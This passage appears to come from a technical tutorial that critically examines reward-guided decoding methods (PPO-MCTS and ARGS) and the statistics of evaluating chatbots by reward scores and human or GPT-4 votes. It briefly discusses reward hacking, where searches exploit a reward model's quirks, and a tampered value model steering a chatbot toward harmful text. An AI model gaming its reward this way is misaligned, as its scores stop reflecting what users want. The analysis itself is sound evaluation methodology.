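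Adding 10 to every score in the example shows how this happens. The answers are no better or worse, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. But if untried words start at zero, the search visits salt, finds a value of 10, and compares it with words that have only a bonus. Water's bonus never gets much above 1 over 20 simulations. The search would need about 1,600 simulations to reach water, so with 20 it would visit only salt. If the branches start at V, all three begin at 9.67 and the search makes the same visits as in the table.

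### What happens to the KL penalty

The r in the backup stage is PPO's KL penalty, applied during the search. For each token it equals −β × log(new probability / reference probability), where β is the penalty's weight. If PPO training had raised the probability of "detergent" from 5% to 15%, the log term would be log 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the decoder would subtract 0.11 from that branch, and the search would still choose "detergent" but by a smaller margin.

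Computing the penalty requires the reference model and the exact settings of the PPO run, which aren't always available. Some PPO programs rescale the rewards in each training batch by an unrecorded factor, and others adjust β during training without saving its final value. In such cases Liu and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with V̄(s′), which drops the penalty for the tokens on the path. They did this in the chatbot experiment, but they warn that it increases the risk of reward hacking, which means finding text that scores well because of the reward model's mistakes.

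Two features of the method limit that risk. The value model was trained to predict returns that include the penalties, so its estimates should still be lower for text about to incur large penalties. The decoder also chooses only from the policy's k most probable tokens and gives the more probable ones a larger bonus, which keeps its output fairly close to what the policy would have written.

### The chatbot experiment

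For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained a reward model on a mixture of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned the policy on the helpfulness data, then trained it with PPO for 50 steps. The value model started as a copy of the reward model. The test prompts came from the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long, and the search used 20 simulations per token.

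The reward model then scored the answers from four decoding methods, all applied to the same policy:

| Decoding method | Mean reward score | Difference from ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding (nucleus sampling) | 1.7176 | |
| Stepwise value guidance | 0.8945 | −0.8231 |
| Tree search guided by the reward model | 1.7004 | −0.0172 |
| PPO-MCTS | 1.7532 | +0.0356 |

Stepwise value guidance is the token-by-token form of reward-guided decoding. The value model rates the k most probable tokens, and the decoder samples according to those ratings alone. The large drop in reward probably comes from ignoring the policy's probabilities within that shortlist. When ten tokens have nearly equal values, the decoder picks each about 10% of the time, even one that the policy gave a probability of 0.1%. Over a long answer, such choices would make the text odd. In the group's sentiment experiments,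 this method did make the text much less fluent.

The search guided by the reward model tests whether the value model is necessary. It scored slightly below ordinary decoding, even though the same reward model scored the final answers. That fits the argument that reward models are poor at evaluating unfinished text, though the gap between the two searches is only 0.05.

Liu and colleagues posted the paper in September 2023 and revised it that October and again in April 2024. The first version, *Making PPO Even Better*, reports that human raters preferred PPO-MCTS in 16% of comparisons, preferred ordinary decoding in 11% and called the other 73% ties. The later versions report only the 5-point difference. Excluding ties gives PPO-MCTS a win rate of 59%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5%.

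In nearly three quarters of the comparisons, the raters had no preference between an answer written with tree search and one written without it. How much to trust the remaining votes depends on their number, which the paper doesn't give. Its appendix gives the number of prompts, the number of crowdworkers per comparison and the questions they answered for the human studies of two other tasks, but not for the chat study. The README in the group's public code repository, which presents a decoding plugin for people who have their own policy and value model, doesn't mention the chat study either.

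### How much of the gain came from searching

PPO-MCTS added search and took the most-visited token at every step, while the baseline chose tokens at random by nucleus sampling, with p = 0.9 and, according to the first version of the paper, a temperature of 0.7. Some of the 0.04 gain may therefore come from removing randomness, which takes no extra compute.

The wine-stain example, whose scores are invented, shows that this could matter. The mean reward score is about −0.12 with the baseline's settings and 0 with greedy decoding from the same policy, without any search or reward model. On real prompts, greedy decoding could just as well do worse, since Holtzman and colleagues found that always choosing probable text can produce repetition. Running the PPO policy with greedy decoding would have settled the question, but the chat results don't include that test.

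The search guided by the reward model didn't beat the baseline, so if it also took the most-visited token each time, greedy choice alone wasn't enough to do so. But a bad guide could have cancelled a gain from greedy choice, so we can't tell much from this result about how much of the 0.04 came from greedy choice.

The baseline may also understate how well the policy can perform, if nucleus sampling hurt this chatbot's answers as it seems to have hurt those of Anthropic's chatbot. With a gain this small, the choice of sampling settings could determine which method scores higher.

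A separate problem is that the same reward model supplied the rewards for PPO, served as the starting point for the value model that guided the search, and scored the results. If it scored long apologies too highly, for example, the value model would probably steer the search toward them and the scores would go up. A held-out reward model would have provided a better test, since a search can exploit one reward model's quirks, just as Anthropic's policies did in the test with split data.

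The human votes are the only evidence here that doesn't depend on the reward model, and they favor PPO-MCTS, so the gain probably isn't pure reward hacking. But the raters compared the same two systems, so their votes can't separate the effect of searching from that of greedy choice.

Liu and colleagues also report one average across all prompts, which could hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate scores for the two kinds of prompts would have shown whether the search improved both.

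### Larger effects on other tasks

The stronger evidence for PPO-MCTS comes from the other three tasks in the paper. In the sentiment task, the policy had to continue a negative text in a positive way, or the reverse. One prompt begins "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", and the PPO policy's most likely next word is "bad", which leads to another negative sentence. The search looks ahead and chooses "person", which leads to a positive sentence.

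In the toxicity task, the policy had to continue prompts without being rude or disrespectful. In the remaining task, which the paper calls knowledge introspection, it had to write background knowledge that helps another model answer a commonsense question. The table gives the main results beside those for chat.

| Task | Automatic measure | Ordinary decoding | PPO-MCTS | Raters preferring ordinary decoding | Raters preferring PPO-MCTS |
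|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Continuations on target | 52.44% | 86.72% | 27% | 49% |
| Negative sentiment | Continuations on target | 65.28% | 91.09% | 29% | 47% |
| Toxicity | Average of the worst score per prompt (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 | 19% | 27% |
| Knowledge | Accuracy of the model answering the question | 58.69% | 59.11% | no human study | no human study |
| Chat | Mean reward score | 1.7176 | 1.7532 | 11% | 16% |

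In the sentiment task, crowdworkers judged 400 pairs of continuations, with three workers for each pair, and favored the search by about 20 points for both positive and negative sentiment. Greedy choice can't explain this preference, because the decoder sampled from the visit counts with τ = 2, which flattens them considerably. A value model evidently can steer a PPO-trained policy toward its goal.

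The raters also judged whether each continuation was relevant and followed logically from the prompt. They preferred ordinary decoding, by 44% to 37% for positive sentiment and 50% to 30% for negative. The paper says that the search maintains topicality, but for negative sentiment its deficit on relevance was about as large as its lead on sentiment. Some loss of relevance is natural when the task is to continue a text in the opposite mood. In the toxicity task, where the goal doesn't conflict with the prompt in this way, raters found the search's continuations more relevant, by 45% to 37%.

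Sentiment is also a much easier target than a good chatbot answer. One word can decide whether a sentence is positive, and a search that looks a few tokens ahead can find that word. Helpfulness depends on the whole answer, and 20 simulations can't reach far into an answer of up to 256 tokens, so the value model has to predict how nearly all of it will turn out. The sentiment policies also left more room for improvement, since almost half of the continuations that should have been positive weren't. The sentiment search also used 50 simulations per token. When Liu and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 50 on that task, more simulations generally hit the target more often but made the text somewhat less fluent. A longer search might also have raised the chat score further.

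The knowledge result is more like the chat result. The question-answering model was right 55.07% of the time without background knowledge. Knowledge from ordinary decoding added 3.62 percentage points, and knowledge from PPO-MCTS added 4.04. The paper correctly describes the difference as a 12% increase in usefulness, but it is a gain of 0.42 points in accuracy.

On the sentiment task, Liu and colleagues also asked whether more training would do the job as well as searching. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model (GPT-2 XL here) finds the text more predictable. For positive sentiment the results were:

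| Training and decoding | On target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.44% | 3.57 |
| PPO with 4 times more steps | 75.50% | 3.87 |
| PPO with 9 times more steps | 86.34% | 4.12 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.72% | 3.42 |
| PPO with 4 times more steps, plus MCTS | 96.16% | 3.72 |

With enough extra training, the policy matched the search on target rate, but its text became less predictable, a sign that it had drifted further from normal language. This supports the group's view that search raises the reward with less drift than prolonged training does. The last row is perhaps more useful to a developer because it shows that search and extra training can be combined. The chat policy had only 50 steps of PPO, and the paper doesn't report a longer run, so a little more training might also have gained 0.04.

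### The cost, and what else it could buy

Each simulation runs both the policy and the value model. If the two are the same size, Liu and colleagues estimate that a search with S simulations per token naively takes 2S times as much computation as ordinary decoding. That is 40 times as much for the chatbot, which used 20 simulations, and 100 times for the sentiment task, which used 50. A 256-token chatbot answer would take 10,240 model runs instead of 256. The actual computation is lower because, after choosing a token, the decoder can keep the part of the tree below it. The saving depends on how many simulations went down that branch.

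For the same computation, best-of-n could draw about 40 complete answers, so it is the obvious method to compare with tree search. It is also simpler to run, because it can generate answers in parallel, while each tree-search simulation depends on the ones before it. Anthropic's crowdworkers had found best-of-n answers clearly more helpful as n rose to 64, although that model hadn't had PPO training. The paper gives no best-of-n result for chat.

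Liu and colleagues do report best-of-n results for sentiment and toxicity, and best-of-n did badly on both. Choosing the best of 50 continuations met the positive-sentiment target 51.47% of the time, slightly below the 52.44% for a single draw. In the toxicity task, choosing the best of 20 reduced the toxicity score by 5%, compared with 34% for PPO-MCTS. They conclude that PPO-MCTS outperforms best-of-n.

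The sentiment figure is suspicious, however. Picking one of the 50 at random would also put about 52% on target, so the selection seems to have had no effect. This is probably because the group used the value model to choose among the finished texts. They note elsewhere in the paper that PPO doesn't train the value model to match the reward of a finished text. A reward model selects better. In the appendix to the first version, using one as the selector for best-of-n raised the on-target rate of a policy without PPO training from 22.59% to 37.28%. The comparison therefore shows that the value model is bad at choosing among finished texts. It is weaker evidence of how PPO-MCTS would compare with best-of-n as people normally use it.

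Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes extra computation, and they caution that it could lead a chatbot to write harmful text that ordinary decoding would have avoided, especially if someone tampered with the value model. They mainly recommend that developers save their value models after PPO so that others can use them. Storing a file takes little effort, and the sentiment results alone are a good reason to do it.

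Later researchers have tried to make the value model more accurate and to reduce the computation needed to consult it at every token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, argue that existing methods estimate values inaccurately and that the errors make guided text worse. They propose refining the estimates over several rounds, and published the work in 2026 as *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million worked solutions to reasoning problems. Their search compares whole blocks of text instead of single tokens, and it made better use of extra computation than best-of-n or a majority vote among answers. Reasoning problems suit this approach because the value model can be trained on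 whether each solution is right, whereas a chatbot's value model can be trained only on the reward model's scores.

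## What a gain of 0.04 and a five-point margin can show

In Liu and colleagues' test, tree search raised a chatbot's mean reward score by 0.0356, and the chatbot won 5 percentage points more of its human comparisons than it lost. A developer deciding whether to use the method would want to know whether these gains are due to chance, whether they are large enough to matter, and whether the scores and votes measure what people want. More data can rule out chance but helps much less with the other two questions.

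### Turning the score gain into a win rate

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 0.0356 into a win rate of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.0356)), or 50.9%. Ordinary decoding would win the other 49.1%, so the predicted margin is 1.8 points. For gaps this small, the margin is about half the gap.

This prediction assumes that the reward model is calibrated for text written with tree search, and that every prompt gained the same 0.0356. It also assumes that the scores are on the reward model's original scale. Some PPO programs rescale scores to a standard deviation of 1, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they did this for the chatbot. If they did, and the original standard deviation was 2, the gain on the original scale was 0.071 and the predicted win rate is 51.8%.

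The human result corresponds to a gain larger than 0.04. If each tie counts as half a win, tree search won 52.5% of the comparisons, which would require a gain of about 0.10. If ties are left out, it won 59%, which would require a gain of about 0.37.

People therefore seem to have liked the search more than the scores predicted. Bai and colleagues found the opposite for PPO training, where crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots by less than predicted. But the difference between a 1.8-point and a 5-point margin is well within the chance error of a human study with a few hundred comparisons, so it may not need an explanation.

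### When the mean score and the win rate disagree

In the earlier example of methods A and B, the method with the higher mean score had the lower predicted win rate. A new method can also lower the mean score and still win most comparisons. Suppose it gains 0.2 on nine prompts and loses 2.0 on the tenth. Its mean change is (9 × 0.2 − 2.0) / 10 = −0.02, so it is worse by mean reward. A judge who always picks the higher-scoring answer will still prefer it nine times in ten.

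The disagreement remains if the judge doesn't always prefer the higher-scoring response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the new method a 55.0% chance of being preferred on each of the nine prompts and an 11.9% chance on the tenth, for an average of 50.7%. Applying the formula to the mean change of −0.02 instead gives 49.5%.

The answers differ because the curve that relates score gaps to win rates, called a sigmoid, is S-shaped. It is steepest at zero, where an extra 0.1 adds 2.5 points to the win rate, and it flattens further out because a win rate can't go below 0 or above 100%. At the slope near zero, a loss of 2.0 would lower the win rate by 50 points, but on the real curve it lowers it by only 38. The nine small gains add about 5 points each, or 45 in total, which outweighs the loss. Averaging the scores first counts the loss at its full size, so converting the average score gap to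 a win rate generally gives a different result from averaging the win rates.

If the score differences followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.0356 and a standard deviation of 1, the average predicted win rate for tree search would fall only slightly, from 50.9% to 50.7%. In that case, a judge who always picked the higher-scoring answer would choose tree search 51.4% of the time.

When a chatbot gives slightly better answers to nine prompts and a much worse answer to the tenth, someone has to read the tenth answer to decide whether to trust the mean score or the win rate. If that answer helps someone commit a crime, the nine small gains may not make up for it, and the win rate doesn't reflect how serious the loss is. If the reward model has merely misjudged an unusual answer, the mean is misleading.

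### How many votes a five-point margin needs

To find the chance error in a margin, count each comparison as +1 if the new method wins, −1 if it loses and 0 if it ties. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the average is the margin, w − l. The average square is w + l, so the variance is w + l − (w − l)². With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the margin, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

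SE = sqrt((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed margin. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true margin. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no preference.

Without a tie rate, the tree-search paper's "5% (absolute) higher win rate" could mean 52.5% against 47.5% or 55% against 45%. The table shows how much the number of comparisons depends on which one is meant.

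| Wins, ties and losses | Margin | Comparisons for the interval to exclude zero | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5%, 0, 47.5% | 5 points | 1,540 | 3,140 |
| 16%, 73%, 11% | 5 points | 410 | 840 |
| 55%, 0, 45% | 10 points | 385 | 785 |

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference. The smaller numbers give only about 50% power, because the observed margin will fall below the true one in half of all experiments. Raising the power to 80% takes about twice as many comparisons.

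The middle row uses the percentages from the first version of the paper. It needs far fewer comparisons than the top row because ties don't move the margin, which leaves less random variation to average out.

Liu and colleagues used 200 pairs of texts in their human study of toxicity and 400 in their study of sentiment. They don't report the number for the chatbot, but it may be similar. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the interval would be about ±14 points. With the reported ties, it would be about ±7, or from −2 to 12. With 400 comparisons and the same share of ties, it would run from −0.1 to 10.1 and still just include zero. The preference for tree search may well be real, but a study of either size would not quite establish it.

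### Planning a study of human preferences

The most useful recent guide to planning such a study is *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which gives the number of votes needed when there are no ties:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%, and δ is the winner's share minus 50%. For a split of 52.5% to 47.5%, δ is 0.025 and the margin between the two systems is 0.05. Using the margin as δ would make the study a quarter of the required size. Detecting this split with 90% power takes about 4,200 votes.

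The paper recommends estimating δ from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes. In its example, one system wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the true δ could be near zero or three times the estimate. A pilot that small can reveal a strong preference but estimates a weak one poorly. It is safer to choose the smallest difference that would matter and make the study large enough to detect it.

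Choosing prompts selectively doesn't help much either. The paper proves that when weak preferences occur across many kinds of prompt, no scheme for directing votes to the most informative prompts does substantially better than sampling prompts in their usual proportions. When the study reran old votes from MT-Bench, a curated set of chat questions, such a scheme raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

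A study that doesn't detect a difference hasn't shown that two chatbots are equally good. To support the conclusion that they are, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a range too small to matter.

### Several raters on one pair

Experimenters often ask several people to judge the same pair of answers, but three votes on one pair provide less information than one vote on each of three pairs. If one answer is plainly better, all three people will probably choose it, and the extra votes reveal little about other prompts.

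If each pair gets m votes, and votes on the same pair have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the chatbot study had 200 pairs with three votes each and a correlation of 0.5. Its 600 votes would be worth 300 independent votes. Treating all 600 as independent would give an interval for the margin of 1 to 9 points, which excludes zero, but the correct interval would run from −1 to 11.

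Votes by the same person are also related. A rater who likes long answers will favor them on every pair. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They simulated a model that matched human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its ratings changed at random, then tested whether they could tell the two apart. On a dataset in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments for toxicity, 500 ratings seemed to be enough on several measures when they ignored who gave each rating. When they took the batches into account, the number rose to 2,500. These people rated single comments, so the effect on choices between chatbot answers could be larger or smaller.

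Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more raters per item than the usual three to five, though the best number in their simulations ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the dataset and the measure. More votes per item help show how much people disagree. With a fixed number of votes, spreading them over more prompts and people gives a better estimate of the overall margin.

A weak influence on all the votes can limit what a study of any size can show. By the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, if every vote has a correlation of 0.001 with every other, no number of votes can provide more information than 1,000 independent ones. A study could then never reach the 1,540 required for a no-tie split of 52.5% to 47.5%. The paper found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every vote there concerned a different prompt, and the test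 didn't cover correlation between votes by the same person.

### How many prompts a gain of 0.0356 needs

For reward scores, the standard error of the mean difference between the two methods is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. If that standard deviation is 1, the 95% interval around a mean difference of 0.0356 excludes zero with about (1.96 / 0.0356)² = 3,030 prompts, and 80% power requires about 6,190. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the 3,030 falls to about 760, and with 2 it rises to about 12,100. Liu and colleagues report neither the standard deviation nor the number of test prompts.

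Comparing the methods on the same prompts, known as pairing, keeps these numbers down. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions, because it reduces error and needs no extra prompts. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. The variance of the differences is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If each method answered a separate set of prompts, the variance would be 2 and each set would need about 6,060 prompts.

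Some of the remaining error comes from the random choice of tokens during decoding. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that this randomness usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. The results may be different for reward scores on chat.

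In the chatbot experiment, nearly all of this randomness came from the baseline, because the search always took the most-visited token. Suppose the randomness accounted for half the variance of 1. Averaging the scores of five ordinary answers per prompt would lower the variance to 0.5 + 0.5 / 5 = 0.6, and the number of prompts needed from 3,030 to about 1,820. The extra answers would add relatively little compute, since one tree-search answer may take as much as 40 ordinary ones. Using greedy decoding for the baseline would remove its randomness but change the method being tested, which is why Miller advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce error.

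All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. In HH-RLHF, several prompts can come from successive turns of one conversation, and the difference between the methods may be similar on all of them. Miller uses clustered standard errors for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

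The right interval also depends on which prompts the claim is about. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. On a fixed set, the choice of questions adds no error, so the interval can be narrower. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A developer choosing a decoding method needs the wider interval, because users will write new prompts.

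### Other training runs and other settings

A narrow interval for one trained chatbot doesn't show that the method would help another. PPO training depends on random choices, usually controlled by a number called a seed, and a different seed produces a different policy and value model. Both decoding methods used the same policy in this experiment, so an unusually good policy wouldn't obviously favor either, but an unusually good value model could make the search look better than it usually is.

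To test this, researchers would repeat the training with several seeds and measure the gain each time. Suppose five runs gave gains of 0.06, 0.01, −0.02, 0.09 and 0.04. The mean is 0.036, but with only five runs the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.02 to 0.09. Adding prompts would not narrow it much if most of the variation came from training.

Seeds matter even more in a comparison of two training methods. Wang compared models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering test, statistically significant differences between them appeared more often than chance alone would produce. On another test, such differences were less common. A significant difference between two sets of weights can therefore be real but unrelated to the training method.

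Researchers can also produce a false gain by trying many settings and reporting the best. Suppose they test ten settings on 1,000 prompts, each setting is exactly as good as the baseline, and the gain on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 1. Each setting's measured gain then has a standard error of 0.032. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 0.049 on average, more than the tree search achieved, and there is a 22% chance that at least one setting will look significantly better than the baseline.

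The tree-search paper lists 17 combinations of settings for the sentiment task, where the gain of 34 percentage points was far too large to come from picking the best one. It lists only one combination for chat, and Liu and colleagues don't mention how they chose it. The simplest protection against selection effects is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and report the result on another. Researchers can also require stronger evidence. If they tried ten settings, they could divide the usual 5% error rate by ten, which would roughly double the 3,030 prompts needed.

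Evaluators have similar freedom in choosing the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated from Chatbot Arena data that better-designed evaluations that average over such choices would cut the room for gaming a benchmark by about 43%.

### Whether the gain is large enough to matter

A real difference can be too small to matter. With a million prompts and a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 0.002 would be statistically significant, though it predicts a win rate of only 50.05%.

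If the human result is accurate, switching to tree search would bring a net gain of 5 preferred answers in every 100. That could be worthwhile across millions of answers if the search added no cost, but it may make each answer up to 40 times as expensive. That seems too expensive for a short chat about laundry, but it might be worth paying where a slightly better answer is valuable, if the gain occurs on those prompts.

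The 59% win rate, which excludes ties, is reasonable for testing whether the preference is real, but the margin over all comparisons is a better guide to how often a user would benefit.

Comparing the whole interval with the smallest worthwhile difference helps show whether a result is precise enough to act on. The interval from −2 to 12 points in the example with 200 comparisons would be compatible with a method that does slight harm and with one whose benefit is more than twice as large as reported. A developer who needed a margin of at least 5 points to justify the cost couldn't decide on that evidence.

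### Whether the measure reflects what people want

More prompts give a more precise estimate of the reward model's score, but they don't remove the reward model's errors from it. Suppose the reward model overrates tree-search answers by 0.03 on average, so that only 0.0056 of the measured gain is real. With 100,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, the interval would run from 0.029 to 0.042 and would not contain the true gain.

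Changing the judge can reveal errors of this kind. Messing had three language models judge 141 chatbot answers for safety and found that differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result. In that study and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included them. Judging more answers with the same model doesn't remove this error, but averaging over several judges reduces it. But judges that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong, so Messing treats their correctness as a separate question that requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

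Human votes on the chatbot's answers come closer to what the developer wants to know, but they depend on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them. Liu and colleagues don't report what they asked raters in the chatbot study. Given the same pair of answers, a rater asked to pick the more helpful one could reasonably choose differently from a rater asked to pick the less harmful one, and a five-point margin means something different in each case.

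## Reward-guided token search judged by language models

Many tests of decoding methods use an LLM judge instead of human votes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) tested a simpler relative of tree search this way in *ARGS*. They report that it raised the average reward by 19.56% and that GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those from greedy decoding on 64.33% of prompts.

Both numbers are hard to interpret, because the percentage depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point and the win-tie rate includes ties, whose number the paper doesn't report. ARGS probably beat greedy decoding, but the paper gives little reason to think it beat ordinary sampling.

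### How ARGS chooses a token

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, is a token-by-token form of reward-guided decoding. For each of the k most probable next tokens, it computes

score(v) = log p(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far, v)

Here p is the language model's probability for token v, r is the reward model's reward for the unfinished answer with v added, and w is a weight. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score. A stochastic version samples each token with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ is a temperature. Unlike PPO-MCTS, ARGS doesn't look ahead and doesn't need PPO training or a value model.

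In the wine-stain example, the log-probabilities of "salt", "water" and "detergent" are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.90, and their rewards are 0, −1 and 1. With w = 1, "salt" scores −0.69 and "detergent" −0.90, so the greedy version still selects "salt". With w = 1.5, "detergent" scores −0.40, so the greedy version selects it instead. Adding a constant to every reward would change neither choice. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling w, so a weight that works with one reward model may be far too large or too small for another.

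For the main experiment, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, without reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on the dataset's comparisons, and it scored the preferred answer higher in 74.58% of validation pairs. They chose w = 1.5 and k = 10 using validation data, which avoids the selection effects of tuning on the test prompts. They then used each decoding method to generate answers of up to 128 tokens to test prompts, and scored all the answers with the reward model that had guided ARGS.

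### A reward 19.56% higher

The mean reward was 5.732 with greedy decoding and 6.872 with ARGS, a gain of 1.14 points, or 19.9% (slightly more than the paper states). Adding a constant to every score would change this percentage without changing the answers. The rise would be 7% if the reward model had added 10 to every score, and 156% if it had subtracted 5.

Two gains can rank differently by percentage than by points. ARGS raised the mean reward of LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning from 3.981 to 5.026, which is a larger gain in percentage terms (26%) but a smaller one in points (1.05). A better summary would divide the gain by the standard deviation of the scores for different answers to the same prompt, because that ratio doesn't depend on the reward's zero point or scale.

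The reward gains of ARGS (1.14) and tree search (0.04) can't be compared directly, because the scores come from different reward models and tree search started from a policy that PPO had already trained for high reward.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of 1.14 in mean reward into a predicted win rate of 76% for ARGS against greedy decoding. The predicted rate is 85% against nucleus sampling, whose mean reward was only 5.117. In GPT-4's judgments, ARGS would have won only 64% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 55% with nucleus sampling, even if every tie counted as a win. Applying the formula to average rewards could explain some of the difference, but the reward model had also helped choose the words it scored, so its scores for ARGS were probably too high.

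### What a win-tie rate leaves out

GPT-4 compared ARGS with four other methods on 300 prompts. It scored both answers in each comparison from 1 to 10, so a tie presumably means equal scores. Khanov and colleagues report only the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied.

Suppose two systems are equally good and tie on a share t of the prompts. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-tie rate of

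t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

Setting this equal to 64.33% gives t = 28.7%. ARGS won or tied 193 comparisons and lost 107. If 86 of the 193 were ties, ARGS won as many comparisons as it lost, and GPT-4's judgments favored neither method overall. The table gives this break-even tie rate for each opponent. Contrastive search, the only method in the table not yet introduced, avoids tokens too similar to the text before them.

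| Opponent | Opponent's mean reward | ARGS wins or ties | ARGS loses | Ties that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.732 | 193 (64.33%) | 107 | 86 (28.7%) |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 186 (62.00%) | 114 | 72 (24.0%) |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 166 (55.33%) | 134 | 32 (10.7%) |
| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 163 (54.33%) | 137 | 26 (8.7%) |

A similar experiment suggests how many ties to expect. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions for HH-RLHF prompts and reported wins and ties separately. In each comparison, 8% to 15% of the judgments were ties. If 15% of the judgments in the ARGS study were ties, ARGS would have beaten greedy decoding by 148 wins to 107 but lost to top-k sampling by 118 to 137. At 8%, ARGS and top-k sampling would have had almost the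 same number of wins. The ARGS study's tie rate could have been different, since Rashid and colleagues found that their judge almost never declared a tie on a summarization task.

Greedy decoding is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the reward term, because the greedy version of ARGS differs from it only in that term, a control the tree-search experiment lacked. But a developer choosing a decoding method needs to know whether ARGS beats the best alternative, and greedy decoding was probably the weakest of the four ordinary methods by GPT-4's judgments. It also had the highest mean reward of the four, so the reward model and GPT-4 seem to have ranked these methods quite differently.

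Later papers also use win-tie rates. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to compare several decoding methods with the untreated model on HH-RLHF, and lists the untreated model at 50%. If 12% of comparisons were ties, an equally good method would score 56%, so a score above 50% is not necessarily an improvement, though the listed baseline makes it look like one. At that tie rate, ARGS would be level with the untreated model on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 56.33%, and slightly worse on an 8-billion-parameter one, where it scored 52.67%.

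### Scoring an unfinished answer

A reward model's training loss depends only on its scores for finished answers, so the scores it gives partial answers don't affect the loss. Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to partial text. In their extreme example, the model gives every unfinished answer a score of zero and gives a meaningful score only when the last token arrives. With such a model, ARGS would write almost the entire answer without guidance.

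The theorem shows what training permits, but real reward models may behave better because they use the same weights for finished and unfinished text, so some of what they learn about one should carry over to the other. They could still make mistakes. For example, an answer that begins "Robbing a bank usually starts with" may end in a useful warning, but a decoder that scores each word as it is generated could reject the opening.

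Rashid and colleagues also ran a small human test. They took 40 pairs of forum-post summaries, left some whole and cut the rest to a quarter, a half or three quarters of their length, and had two people pick the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. One would expect this pattern from the theorem, but with only about ten pairs at each length, the percentages are very rough.

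Xie and colleagues tested the same problem on HH-RLHF itself. They cut both answers in each pair at the same point and checked whether reward models scored the preferred answer's opening higher. The models did so in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. No reward model could reach the 100% that the researchers treat as ideal, because two answers may begin with the same five words and differ only later. Still, a decoder that relies on such scores for every token gets a weak signal early in the answer, when its choices affect everything that follows.

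### Training on partial text

One remedy is to train the reward model on the openings of answers. Rashid and colleagues assume that if people preferred answer A to answer B, the first i tokens of A should also score higher than the first i tokens of B. With enough data, the score gap between two openings then predicts how likely people are to prefer an answer with the first opening to one with the second. This makes the reward model more like a value model, except that it learns from the dataset's answers instead of the policy's own.

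Their method, PARGS, clearly improved on ARGS for summaries, where GPT-4 preferred it 73% of the time with no ties. The gain on HH-RLHF was much less certain. Over 100 prompts, the mean reward was −0.88 for PARGS and −0.97 for ARGS, a difference well within chance error. GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons and ARGS in 40%. Best-of-10, which avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers, beat PARGS by 53% to 36%.

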